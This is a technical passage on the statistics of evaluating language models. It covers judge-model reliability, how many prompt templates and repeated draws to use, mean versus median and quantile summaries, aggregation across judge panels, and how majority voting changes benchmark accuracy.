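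The ranking of the sources is more trustworthy than the percentages. Three judges give a very rough estimate of how much judges in general differ. If their strictness is normally distributed, a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. Messing's intervals also allow for judges outside the panel, so they are too wide for an evaluator who cares only about these three judges, covering the target 99–100% of the time instead of 95%.

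Anand asks a related question about benchmarks that rank AI systems: how much can more items help if there is only one judge? The experiment collected 350,000 judgements of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) by nine judge models. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, it approaches

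system / (system + system × judge),

where the second term in the denominator is the variance that arises because a judge favours some systems over others. Asking the judge about more items doesn't remove its favouritism, so reliability has a ceiling.

The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator would consider using. With six current judge models scoring answers on a 0–5 scale, it was 0.798 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, just short of the conventional target of 0.8, and between 0.829 and 0.929 on the other three sets of items. With all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, it was 0.600 on MT-Bench.

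Improving the scoring instructions cost less than adding judges. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took three judges with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, but 18 with a generic rubric on the same prompts. Under the MT-Bench protocol, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling on reliability to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

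Averaging over judges removes only the errors on which they differ. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to all the models. A large panel of judges can therefore give a narrow interval around a wrong answer, and only an outside standard, such as human labels or real outcomes, would reveal the error.

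### Reordering options or repeating the question

Because position affects judge models, evaluators must decide whether to use extra calls on new orders or on repeats of the same order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who studied decoding noise) that compared six verdicts from a judge model in one order with six split between the two orders. Splitting the verdicts raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

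The gains are small, and the account gives no error bars. But they are in the direction the variance formula predicts, because a new order, like a new template, also brings a new draw. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but an evaluator doesn't need all of them. Rotating the list three times gives four orders, counting the original, in which each option appears once in each position. Two orders are enough for comparing two answers.

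### How many templates to use

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, offer a recipe for choosing the number of templates:

1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest 0.01, or one percentage point, at 90% confidence.
2. Define the pool of prompts, including any changes to format or worked examples as well as wording.
3. Run a cheap reference model on many random prompts from the pool. They use 100. Take random subsets of each size and measure how far each subset's average and variance are from those of all 100. The required number is the smallest size at which nearly all subsets fall within the margin.
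4. Test every model on that number of random prompts, and report the distribution of scores.

The recipe works for any kind of score and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In practice, the third step compares the margin with the 95th percentile of the deviations, which is stricter than the stated 90%. For the average alone, a normal approximation gives similar guidance. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across templates, keeping the average within 1 point of its true value 95% of the time takes (1.96 × 3)², or about 35 templates. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes four.

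The recipe's main weakness is its reliance on a reference model. Lior and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper bound for Llama-3.3-70B, which they then used as the reference for four other models. But on MMLU, the variance of DeepSeek-V3's score across prompts was 0.0031, more than ten times that of Llama-3.3-70B. By the normal approximation, about eight prompts would be enough for Llama-3.3-70B and about 120 for DeepSeek-V3. The recipe could not return 120 even with DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, because it compares subsets with a full set of only 100 prompts, and a subset containing all 100 matches the full set by definition. A small pilot on each model would be safer.

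### Estimating scores for 100 templates

Running a full benchmark under 100 templates takes 100 times as many calls as an ordinary evaluation. An evaluator who wants only the average score can use far fewer by spreading them evenly over templates and items. Estimating how much the templates differ is harder. An MMLU subject has around 250 questions, so two ordinary evaluations use about 500 calls, which is only five for each of 100 templates. A template's average over five answers has a standard error of about 20 points, which would hide real differences between templates.

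*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) solves this with PromptEval, a four-step method that uses the answers to all templates to improve the estimate for each one.

1. **Sample evenly.** Pick a template at random from those with the fewest answers so far. Then pick an item that this template hasn't yet had, again from those with the fewest answers. Repeat until the budget runs out.
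2. **Fit a logistic model.** Give each template t a quality θₜ and each item i a difficulty βᵢ, and assume that the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(θₜ − βᵢ))). If θ is 1, the chance is 73% on an item with difficulty 0 and 27% on one with difficulty 2. The fitting procedure finds the values that best explain the observed answers.
3. **Fill in the missing answers.** For each template, combine the real results with the predicted chances for all other items. If a template got four of its five items right and the model predicts an average of 70% on the remaining 245, its estimated score is (4 + 0.70 × 245)/250, or 70.2%.
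4. **Sort the estimated scores.** The middle of the list estimates the median template, and the score 5% of the way up estimates the 5th percentile.

In more advanced versions, the model predicts a template's quality from features such as its number of line breaks or a numerical summary of its text. The estimate for each template then also draws on results from similar templates.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, using full results for 15 open models under 100 templates, and on the LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard data that Mizrahi and colleagues had released. They gave the method only a small sample of the answers and compared its estimates with the full results. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the quantiles across 100 templates from only as many answers as two ordinary evaluations would use. Even its simplest version was much more accurate than averaging each template's sampled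 answers. Estimating the median often took only 200 answers per task, but estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more.

The model's main assumption also matters most in the tails. The model gives each template a single quality, so a better template is assumed to be better on every item, which Sadrieh's results contradict. This should have little effect on the estimated median. The quality of an unusually good or bad template is harder to estimate from a handful of answers, especially if its features resemble those of ordinary templates.

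PromptEval also works for the instructions given to a judge model. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 templates for GPT-4o-mini, which judged four similar models' responses to AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests. Using about 2% of the possible judgements, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores much more accurately than simple averaging did. In the full data, 36% of the templates changed the ranking of the four models.

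### Dividing calls between items and repeats

With a fixed template, the budget can go to more items or to more draws per item. If new items take no effort to produce, one draw on each of as many items as possible gives the most precise estimate of performance on similar questions. But someone has to write and check new items, and Zhou and colleagues work out when that effort makes repeated draws worthwhile.

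Let a new item cost c and each answer cost g. A budget B pays for N = B/(c + Rg) items with R draws each. Putting this N into the variance from the previous section gives

(data variance + prediction variance/R) × (c + Rg)/B,

which is smallest when

R = √[(prediction variance × c) / (data variance × g)].

On the LeetCode problems, prediction variance was about 0.28 times data variance, so the best number of answers per problem, R, was 0.53 × √(c/g). Sampling more than one answer becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. If a checked problem costs $10 and an answer costs 10 cents, the best R is about five.

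The exact number of draws per problem has little effect on the width of the interval. If problems cost ten times what the evaluator assumed, about 16 draws would be best, but using five makes the interval only 1.3% wider than necessary. If they cost a tenth of what the evaluator assumed, using five makes it 9% wider than necessary.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a different quantity, the average over a fixed list of planned runs. Its main test used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 880 tasks and five recorded results per task for each of 16 model configurations. One answer per task can estimate the average very well, but it doesn't show whether the other four would match it, so an interval that is valid for any set of results has to stay wide.

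With a budget of 1,100 answers, they took one random answer for each of the 880 tasks and a second for 220 of them, then used the number of disagreeing pairs to bound the possible error. This gave narrower 95% intervals than picking 1,100 of the 4,400 results at random in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. Random picking is a weak baseline because it leaves around 200 tasks with no answer. But counting disagreements also helped by itself, since intervals computed from the same answers without that count were more than twice as wide in the median case.

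The method needs many tasks. In constructed examples where all the results for a task agreed and about 10% of tasks got a second answer, its interval was 31% wider than the random design's with 128 tasks but 34% narrower with 512 tasks. It also did badly when each planned run could include several attempts. For agents with up to two attempts per run, it gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

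Cheng and colleagues choose the repeated tasks at random. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, 2026) instead give more repeats to tasks with less predictable results. If the evaluator knew each task's chance of success p, the best number of draws would be proportional to the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 16 draws are available for two tasks with success rates of 50% and 98%. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so the first task should get about 12 draws and the second about 4. The variance of the average score is then 24% lower than with eight draws each. The evaluator must still average the results within each task before averaging across tasks, or the first task would count three times as much as the second.

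Since p is unknown, Shen and colleagues begin with a pilot, taking the same small number of draws on every task to estimate how noisy each one is. A task with three successes in three draws could still have some noise, so their model uses results from all the other tasks as well and never sets a task's noise to zero. They then divide the remaining draws among the tasks, giving each at least one. They fix the length of the pilot and its weight in the final score before seeing any results, which keeps the score estimate unbiased.

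They tested this on 107 model-benchmark pairs, using success rates from 1,024 answers per problem. Compared with equal repetition, the average variance was 12.8% lower with eight draws per task and 33.6% lower with 64, which makes intervals about 7% and 19% narrower. Knowing the success rates exactly would have lowered the variance by about 60%. Only one pair did worse than with equal repetition, by at most 2.4%.

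These savings affect only the draw term, so they matter mainly when both the benchmark and the template are fixed. In the worked example with 200 items, one template and ten draws, that term is 3 out of 168. Cutting it by a third would barely change the overall error.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, apply a similar idea to judge models, whose scores for the same response can vary from call to call. Their method updates its estimate of each response's score variance as the scores come in, and makes more judge calls for the responses whose scores vary most. It is designed to keep the largest error on any single response small, and on two datasets of rated responses that error was smaller than with equal repetition at the same budget. The method therefore suits an evaluator who will use the individual scores, for example to filter training data. Shen and colleagues'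 rule is better suited to a benchmark average because it directly minimises the variance of that average.

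## Averages, medians and quantiles across templates and runs

An evaluator who runs a benchmark under several templates gets a score for each one and has to decide how to summarise the scores. The mean is the average score across templates, the median is the middle score, and a quantile is the score that a given share of templates fall at or below.

### What each summary estimates

The mean estimates the expected score for a template drawn at random from the pool, so it is the summary that matches the marginal score. If the mean is 68% and 500 people each use a random template to ask one random question, we can expect about 340 of them to get a right answer.

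The median is the score of a typical template, with half of the templates scoring at or above it and half at or below it. It is a reasonable guess at the score a developer will get from picking one template and keeping it, but it doesn't measure how badly the worst templates do.

Quantiles describe the rest of the distribution. The quantile Q(p) is the lowest score x such that at least a fraction p of the templates score x or less, so Q(0.5) is the median. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, a method that estimates quantiles with relatively few evaluations. They interpret the 95% quantile as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user new to prompting.

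Quantiles, like the mean, depend on which templates are in the pool, and a real beginner may write a prompt worse than any of them. Estimating a low quantile also requires many templates. With only five, the 5% quantile is the lowest score, and there is a 77% chance that none of the five comes from the worst 5% of the pool.

### Four metrics for different users

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the summary should depend on who will use it. Let ε(i) be a model's accuracy under template i, as a number between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of templates. They define four metrics:

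- **Maximum performance:** MaxP = the largest ε(i).
- **Average performance:** AvgP = (1/n) × Σ ε(i), summing over the templates i.
- **Saturation:** Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP).
- **Combined performance score:** CPS = Sat × MaxP.

MaxP is for a developer who will put every user's input into one fixed template and can look for the best template for each model. The developer should then measure that template's accuracy on new items, since the best template's score is partly luck. AvgP is for companies reporting how a new model performs across paraphrases. CPS is for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, where both the best score and its robustness matter.

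The choice of metric can change the conclusion. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest MaxP, 0.74, but their AvgP was only 0.17 and 0.15, giving them a CPS of about 0.32 and 0.30. Across LMENTRY, models derived from LLaMA were competitive with those derived from T5 under their best templates but tended to have lower averages, because they did extremely badly on many of the paraphrases.

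CPS has an odd property. Substituting the formula for Sat gives

CPS = MaxP × (1 + AvgP − MaxP),

which starts to fall once MaxP exceeds (1 + AvgP)/2. Suppose a model averages 0.50 over 100 templates and scores 0.80 on the best one, so its CPS is 0.56. If its accuracy on that one template rises to 0.90 and nothing else changes, its CPS drops to 0.54. A model can therefore lose points by improving. Reporting MaxP and AvgP separately avoids this and lets readers weigh them as they like.

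### When the mean and the median disagree

Suppose two models have the following scores on five templates. The last row is a variant of model A that fails on two templates.

| Model | Scores (%) | Mean | Median | Lowest | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82, 81, 80, 79, 18 | 68 | 80 | 18 | 0.71 |
| B | 76, 76, 76, 76, 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 0.76 |
| A, second version | 82, 81, 80, 20, 18 | 56.2 | 80 | 18 | 0.61 |

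A's median is 4 points higher than B's, but its mean is 8 points lower. Which comparison is right depends on what produced the score of 18.

A's score of 18 could be a grading error. Karmakar and Chatterjee's five templates had almost this pattern because their scorer couldn't parse the step-by-step answers that one template produced. Such an error barely changes the median but lowers the mean by more than 10 points. Fixing the scorer and regrading the same responses is a better remedy than relying on the median. If A's 18 then becomes 78, its mean is 80 and the two summaries agree.

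If the responses really are wrong, the score of 18 belongs in the result. Model A is then nearly useless on a fifth of the templates, and B is the safer choice for anyone who can't control the wording. The median doesn't show this, because it would be the same whether A scored 18 or 78 on that template.

The evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from either summary, so they have to read some of the responses. A large gap between the mean and the median is an easily computed sign that this is necessary. A small gap is less informative, since a few very good templates can offset a few very bad ones.

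The breakdown point is a formal measure of how well a summary such as the median resists outliers. It is the smallest fraction of the values that someone would have to corrupt to move the summary arbitrarily far. With five scores, it is one fifth for the mean, because one extreme value is enough, and three fifths for the median. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100, so here "arbitrarily far" means outside the range of the uncorrupted scores.

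In the second version of A, two of the five templates fail, but the median is still 80. If a third template failed, the median would drop to about 20. A high breakdown point helps when the outliers are mistakes, but it makes the median a poor way to detect failures that affect a large minority of templates.

### How precise the median is

The median is also less precise than the mean when template scores follow a normal distribution. With many templates, its standard error is about √(π/2), or 1.25, times that of the mean, so matching the mean's precision takes about 57% more templates. With five templates, the ratio is about 1.2.

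More generally, for a large number n of templates, the median's standard error is roughly

1/(2f√n),

where f is the density of scores at the median, meaning how tightly they crowd around it. If most templates score almost the same and a few score far away, f is large and the median can be more precise than the mean. If there is a gap near the middle, f is close to zero and the median becomes very unstable. Suppose 40% of a large pool scores about 20 and the rest about 80. A random sample of five contains at least three bad templates 32% of the time, so about one evaluation in three would report a median near 20 and the others would report one near 80.

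An interval for the median doesn't need a normal distribution. A randomly drawn template has a 50% chance of scoring below the pool's median, so the number that do is like the number of heads in n coin tosses. Sort the scores and take the interval from the jth lowest to the jth highest. It misses the median only if fewer than j templates fall on one side, so its coverage is

1 − 2 × P(fewer than j heads in n tosses).

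With five templates, the interval from the lowest score to the highest covers the pool's median 93.75% of the time. For model A, this interval is 18 to 82. An interval of this kind needs at least six templates to reach 95% coverage. With 20 templates, the interval from the 6th lowest score to the 6th highest covers the median 95.9% of the time.

This interval covers other templates on the same benchmark. To include uncertainty about the items, an evaluator can use a bootstrap, which means resampling both the templates and the items with replacement, recomputing the median, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the middle 95% of the medians. With a handful of templates, the bootstrap interval will also be crude.

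Noise in the individual scores also distorts the extreme quantiles, though it doesn't bias the mean. Suppose the templates' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the 5% quantile appears to be 6.0 points below the average when it is really 4.9 points below. Using more items or draws per template reduces this bias, as does a statistical model that separates the noise from the true differences between templates. Adding more templates doesn't help, because each score is still just as noisy.

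Comparing two models by their medians raises another problem, because their median scores may come from different templates. In this example the models are tested on the same three templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Model D | 65 | 75 | 62 | 67.3 | 65 |
| C minus D | −5 | −5 | +18 | +2.7 | −5 |

C's median score is 5 points higher than D's, but the median of the per-template differences favors D by 5 points. This conflict can't arise with means, because the mean difference always equals the difference between the means. An evaluator who prefers medians should decide in advance which comparison to report. The median of the differences is usually more useful because it compares the models under the same wording.

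### Summarising by item or by run

The same question comes up with repeated draws. For example, a model might answer the same three items in three runs and get a different one wrong each time.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

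The median of the three run scores is 67%, which is what a typical run achieves. Taking the median for each item first gives 1 every time, so the benchmark score becomes 100%, although no run scored above 67%. With an odd number of right-or-wrong marks, the median is whichever mark is more common, so taking it for each item affects accuracy much as voting does. But if an item gets two right answers and three different wrong ones, the median counts it as wrong, while a vote over answers picks the right answer because it is the most frequent.

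Evaluation software can make this choice without the user noticing. An epoch in Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is one repeat of the items. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect normally combines each item's scores across epochs, then calculates accuracy across items. By default it takes the mean across epochs, which preserves the expected score of a single draw. Selecting "median" gives the majority mark on each item, not the score of a typical run. To get a typical run's score, the user has to score each epoch separately and take the median.

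Inspect's other options include "mode", which takes the most common mark, and "majority", which takes a mark only if more than half of the draws agree on it. If four draws split two against two, "majority" leaves the item unscored. Unscored items drop out of the denominator, so accuracy then covers only the items where a majority agreed.

Missing marks can also inflate an average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes an item with one right mark and one epoch that the scorer couldn't grade. The default mean counts this item as fully correct. If a judge model's replies are harder to read when the tested answer is wrong, the score will be too high. The log keeps the raw marks for each epoch, so an evaluator can check how many are missing.

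### Forecasts and other numerical answers

For questions with a numerical answer, the evaluator can average the answers as well as their scores. Forecasting studies often average probabilities and grade them by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

Suppose a model forecasts an event twice, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. The two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 0.75, scores 0.0625. Averaging forecasts before grading gives a better Brier score than averaging the separate grades whenever the forecasts differ. As with majority votes, the two numbers describe different systems, since only the second system combines several forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues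 (2026) sampled five forecasts for each of 965 questions. They graded every forecast separately for their main results and used the median of the five in a robustness check.

When forecasts are well behaved, the method of combining them makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1138 with the median, and 0.1142 with a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest. All three scored much better than a single forecast.

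The aggregation method matters more when some runs fail. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the system makes five forecasts and records 0.5 for any that fails. If the other four are 0.95, one failure lowers the mean to 0.86. Averaging on the log-odds scale, where p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), gives about 0.91, and the median remains 0.95. A failed run contains no information about the event, so it would be simpler to leave it out and report the failure rate separately.

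The median of several sampled forecasts can still change from run to run. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured this with a forecaster built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which searches for news, summarises it, samples five forecasts and takes their median. They ran it twice on 500 questions with different random seeds. The two medians differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 0.5 between runs.

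If the errors are roughly normal, an average difference of 0.06 means each median has a standard error of about 0.05. Sampling 20 forecasts instead of five would halve the standard error if all the variation came from the last step. But the model also writes the search queries and the summaries, and all five forecasts use the same ones. If those change with the seed, extra forecasts won't remove the resulting variation. The evaluator would have to repeat the whole process and combine the final results.

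### Panels of judge models

Many benchmarks use three judge models and take the median of their scores. On *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests understanding of industrial machines, three judges scored each of 6,617 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. All three agreed on 87.5% of the answers, and exactly two agreed on another 11.9%. The median therefore matched the majority score on 99.4% of answers and was 0.5 on the rest, where all three scores differed.

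The choice between median and mean matters more when judges have to use their discretion. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, compared the two on 168,383 sets of three judge scores. On the two parts of the rubric that required the most case-specific judgement, more than half of the scores would have changed by over 0.05 if the benchmark had used the mean. When the judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. *DLawBench* uses the median partly because no judge gave a verdict of 0.67. That is a weak objection to the mean if the aim is a benchmark average, because a split panel often means a borderline answer and 0.67 preserves that information. A better argument for the median is that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't determine the result, although two lenient judges out of three still can.

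The order of aggregation also matters when some raters score an item more than once. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which rates political positions, takes the median of each rater's scores first and then the median across raters. Suppose one model gives 8 in three rounds while two other raters give 2 and 3. The median of all five scores is 8, but the median across the three raters is 3. When the raters differ sharply, the project publishes a range, which shows the disagreement that either median would hide.

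Judges often score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and style. Taking the median for each quality separately can then miss a faulty judge whose scores look plausible one at a time. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) instead proposes the geometric median, which treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The algorithm starts from the mean, then repeatedly recalculates the average, weighting each judge by one divided by their distance from the current point, until the result stops moving.

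Suppose three judges score accuracy and style, in that order. Two sound judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a faulty one gives (0, 5). The midpoint of the sound judges' scores is (2.5, 2.5).

| Summary | Accuracy | Style | Distance from (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Median of each column | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21 | 2.79 | 0.41 |

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 judge models, mostly in panels of three, on three sets of rated responses. They corrupted up to 50% of the judges' scores and measured the distance from the reference ratings. When they replaced 30% of the judgements on HelpSteer 2 with random extreme scores on each quality, the geometric median reduced one panel's error from about 1.45 to 1.18. When they used values far outside the rating scale instead, the mean's error was up to 540 times as large as the geometric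 median's.

The second result has little practical importance, because HelpSteer 2's ratings run from 0 to 4 and a simple range check would catch such values. The failures that Acharya and colleagues observed without tampering were unreadable replies, which the software recorded as all zeros. These affected 0.59% of judgements on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3. When they injected zeros, the geometric median did only slightly better than the mean, and treating unreadable replies as missing would avoid these zeros anyway. The evidence for the geometric median therefore comes mostly from the test with random extremes, and the experiment doesn't show how often real judges produce such values.

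Even then, two faulty judges out of three are enough to break the method, which happens on about 22% of items at a 30% corruption rate. On uncorrupted data, its error was typically about 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. When Acharya and colleagues added unbiased noise instead of gross errors, the mean did slightly better. For a panel with several scores per item, the geometric median helps protect against gross errors with usually little loss of accuracy, but an evaluator should first deal with unreadable and out-of-range replies directly.

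Sometimes the columns only make sense together. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), judge models rule on proposed actions in the style of a wargame, giving each one a difficulty and a modifier that makes success easier. Four judges gave the following rulings on one submission:

| Judge | Difficulty | Modifier | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 11 | +3 | 0.65 |
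| 3 | 17 | +9 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 12 | +6 | 0.75 |

Judges 2 and 3 think success is equally likely, even though the judges' difficulties range from 11 to 17. Taking the median of each score separately gives a difficulty of 13 and a modifier of 4.5, a combination that no judge chose. The project switched to converting each judge's scores into a probability of success and taking the median probability. The two methods differed on 307 of 378 rulings, by about 2 points of difficulty on average and by as much as 7. A geometric median of the raw pairs would still treat judges 2 and 3 as far apart, so the evaluator has to convert the scores into the quantity of interest before combining them.

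### Combining scores from reworded judge prompts

A single judge model can also score each answer under several wordings of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* used an original prompt and four paraphrases, and compared ways of combining the five scores. It uses "majority" for the most common score, which is usually called a plurality, and "plurality" for a score given under more than half of the prompts. To avoid confusion, the table describes the rules instead of using the paper's names for them. It also gives the correlation between the combined scores and human ratings on three datasets.

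| Dataset | Most common score | Mean | Score with over half | Score with over half, otherwise the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The study recommends the rule in the third column, which has the highest correlation every time. But that rule gives a score only when agreement among the prompts reaches a threshold. Across the study's tasks with more than two possible scores, only 58.73% of cases reached it. If the third column leaves out the other cases, as it appears to, it covers an easier set of answers than the first two columns. A fair comparison would calculate the mean's correlation on those same answers.

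The last column is a better comparison because it scores every answer. It does better than the plain mean on Upheld but worse on the other two datasets, so the results don't show that looking for a consensus is better than averaging when every answer needs a score.

The evidence against using the most common score is stronger, since the mean beat it on all three datasets. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that, within a single prompt, the mean of the probabilities a judge model assigns to each possible score consistently worked better than the most likely score. This makes sense for ordered scales. If one answer is scored 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and another 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, their most common score is the same, but the first answer is probably better. The difference between the two methods was often small when the judge reasoned step by step first, because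 the judge then tended to put nearly all the probability on one score.

*Prompt Lottery* acknowledges that it didn't compare five wordings with five samples from one wording, so some of the benefit it found could come from judging more than once rather than from rewording.

Finally, the study tries to save money by training a classifier to predict when the first judgement will match the consensus and the other prompts are unnecessary. It estimates that this cuts the average from five calls to about two. That estimate assumes the classifier skips the extra prompts for 69% of all judgements, but 69% is its success rate on judgements that match the consensus. On tasks with more than two possible scores, only 44% of first judgements matched. If the classifier's error rates are the same there, it would skip the extra prompts about 39% of the time, and the average would be about three calls.

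## Majority voting over answers

Many developers use majority votes to improve a model's answers. In the best-known method, self-consistency, the model reasons through the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0, and the most frequent final answer is used. A vote can raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the model's errors are spread over the items.

### Voting on one item

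Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a yes-or-no item correctly on each draw. An evaluator takes K independent draws, where K is odd. The majority is right if more than half of the draws are right, which has probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(K, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summing over j from (K + 1)/2 to K,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K draws are right. With three draws this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If p is 0.3, it is right only 21.6% of the time. Voting therefore pushes an item's success rate towards 1 if it starts above a half and towards 0 if it starts below. At exactly a half, it stays where it is.

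When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most frequent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give bounds for this case. Let p₁ be the probability of the right answer and p_c that of a wrong answer c. If p₁ is larger than every p_c,

P(vote right) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−K(√p₁ − √p_c)²), summing over the wrong answers c.

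If some wrong answer w is more likely than the right one,

P(vote right) ≤ exp(−K(√p_w − √p₁)²).

As K grows, the first bound approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each. A vote over 100 draws is then right at least 90% of the time, and a vote over 200 draws at least 99.7% of the time. But if the right answer has a probability of 34% and one wrong answer has 56%, a vote over 100 draws is right at most 6.5% of the time.

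The bounds are too loose to predict the result of a small vote. In the first example, the lower bound is negative for fewer than 33 draws.

### Two models that tie on a single draw

Suppose model A has a success rate of 0.8 on 60% of a benchmark's yes-or-no items and 0.3 on the other 40%. Model B has a success rate of 0.6 on every item. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Draws per item | A, easier items | A, harder items | A overall | B overall |
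|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 21.6 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 16.3 | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| 7 | 96.7 | 12.6 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| 21 | 99.9 | 2.6 | 61.0 | 82.6 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 60.0 | 100 |

Models A and B have the same marginal score, but voting helps B much more because B answers every item correctly more than half the time. As samples are added, A's accuracy rises by 3 points and then returns to 60%, the share of items that A answers correctly more than half the time.

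Scores based on different numbers of votes are not comparable, because voting changes the system being evaluated. If A's developer reported a five-vote score and B's developer reported a single-draw score, A would appear to lead by 3 points, even though B is at least as accurate as A for every number of votes.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) note in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU with a majority vote over 32 calls per question.

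### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Chen and colleagues found curves like model A's in real data. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from several benchmarks and varied the number of votes. On MMLU's high school physics questions, accuracy rose and then fell as votes were added. The same happened on AVeriTeC, a set of claims to fact-check, as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. Accuracy rose on the questions where the right answer was the model's most frequent one and fell on the rest. On one of the hard claims, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, the same probabilities as in the example above.

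Having the model discard answers it judged wrong before the vote didn't remove the problem. On the physics questions, accuracy with the filter fell at first and then rose.

The reason a curve can turn is that some items respond to extra votes for longer than others. When the number of draws goes from 2n + 1 to 2n + 3, an item's chance of a right majority changes by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2p − 1).

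The two new votes can change the result only if the previous majority was a single vote. The last factor makes the change positive when p is above a half and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks with every step, most slowly when p is near a half, where p(1 − p) is largest. Model A's easier items have a p(1 − p) of 0.16 and its harder items have 0.21, so the gains on the easier items fade sooner than the losses on the harder ones.

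| Step | Gain on easier items | Loss on harder items | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 draws | 5.76 points | 3.36 points | +2.40 |
| 3 to 5 draws | 2.76 points | 2.12 points | +0.65 |
| 5 to 7 draws | 1.475 points | 1.482 points | −0.007 |

For a benchmark with two kinds of item like this one, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of draws. If a share α of the items has success rate p₁, above a half, and the rest have p₂, below a half, the peak is near

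K = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For model A this gives 5.96, which agrees with the table.

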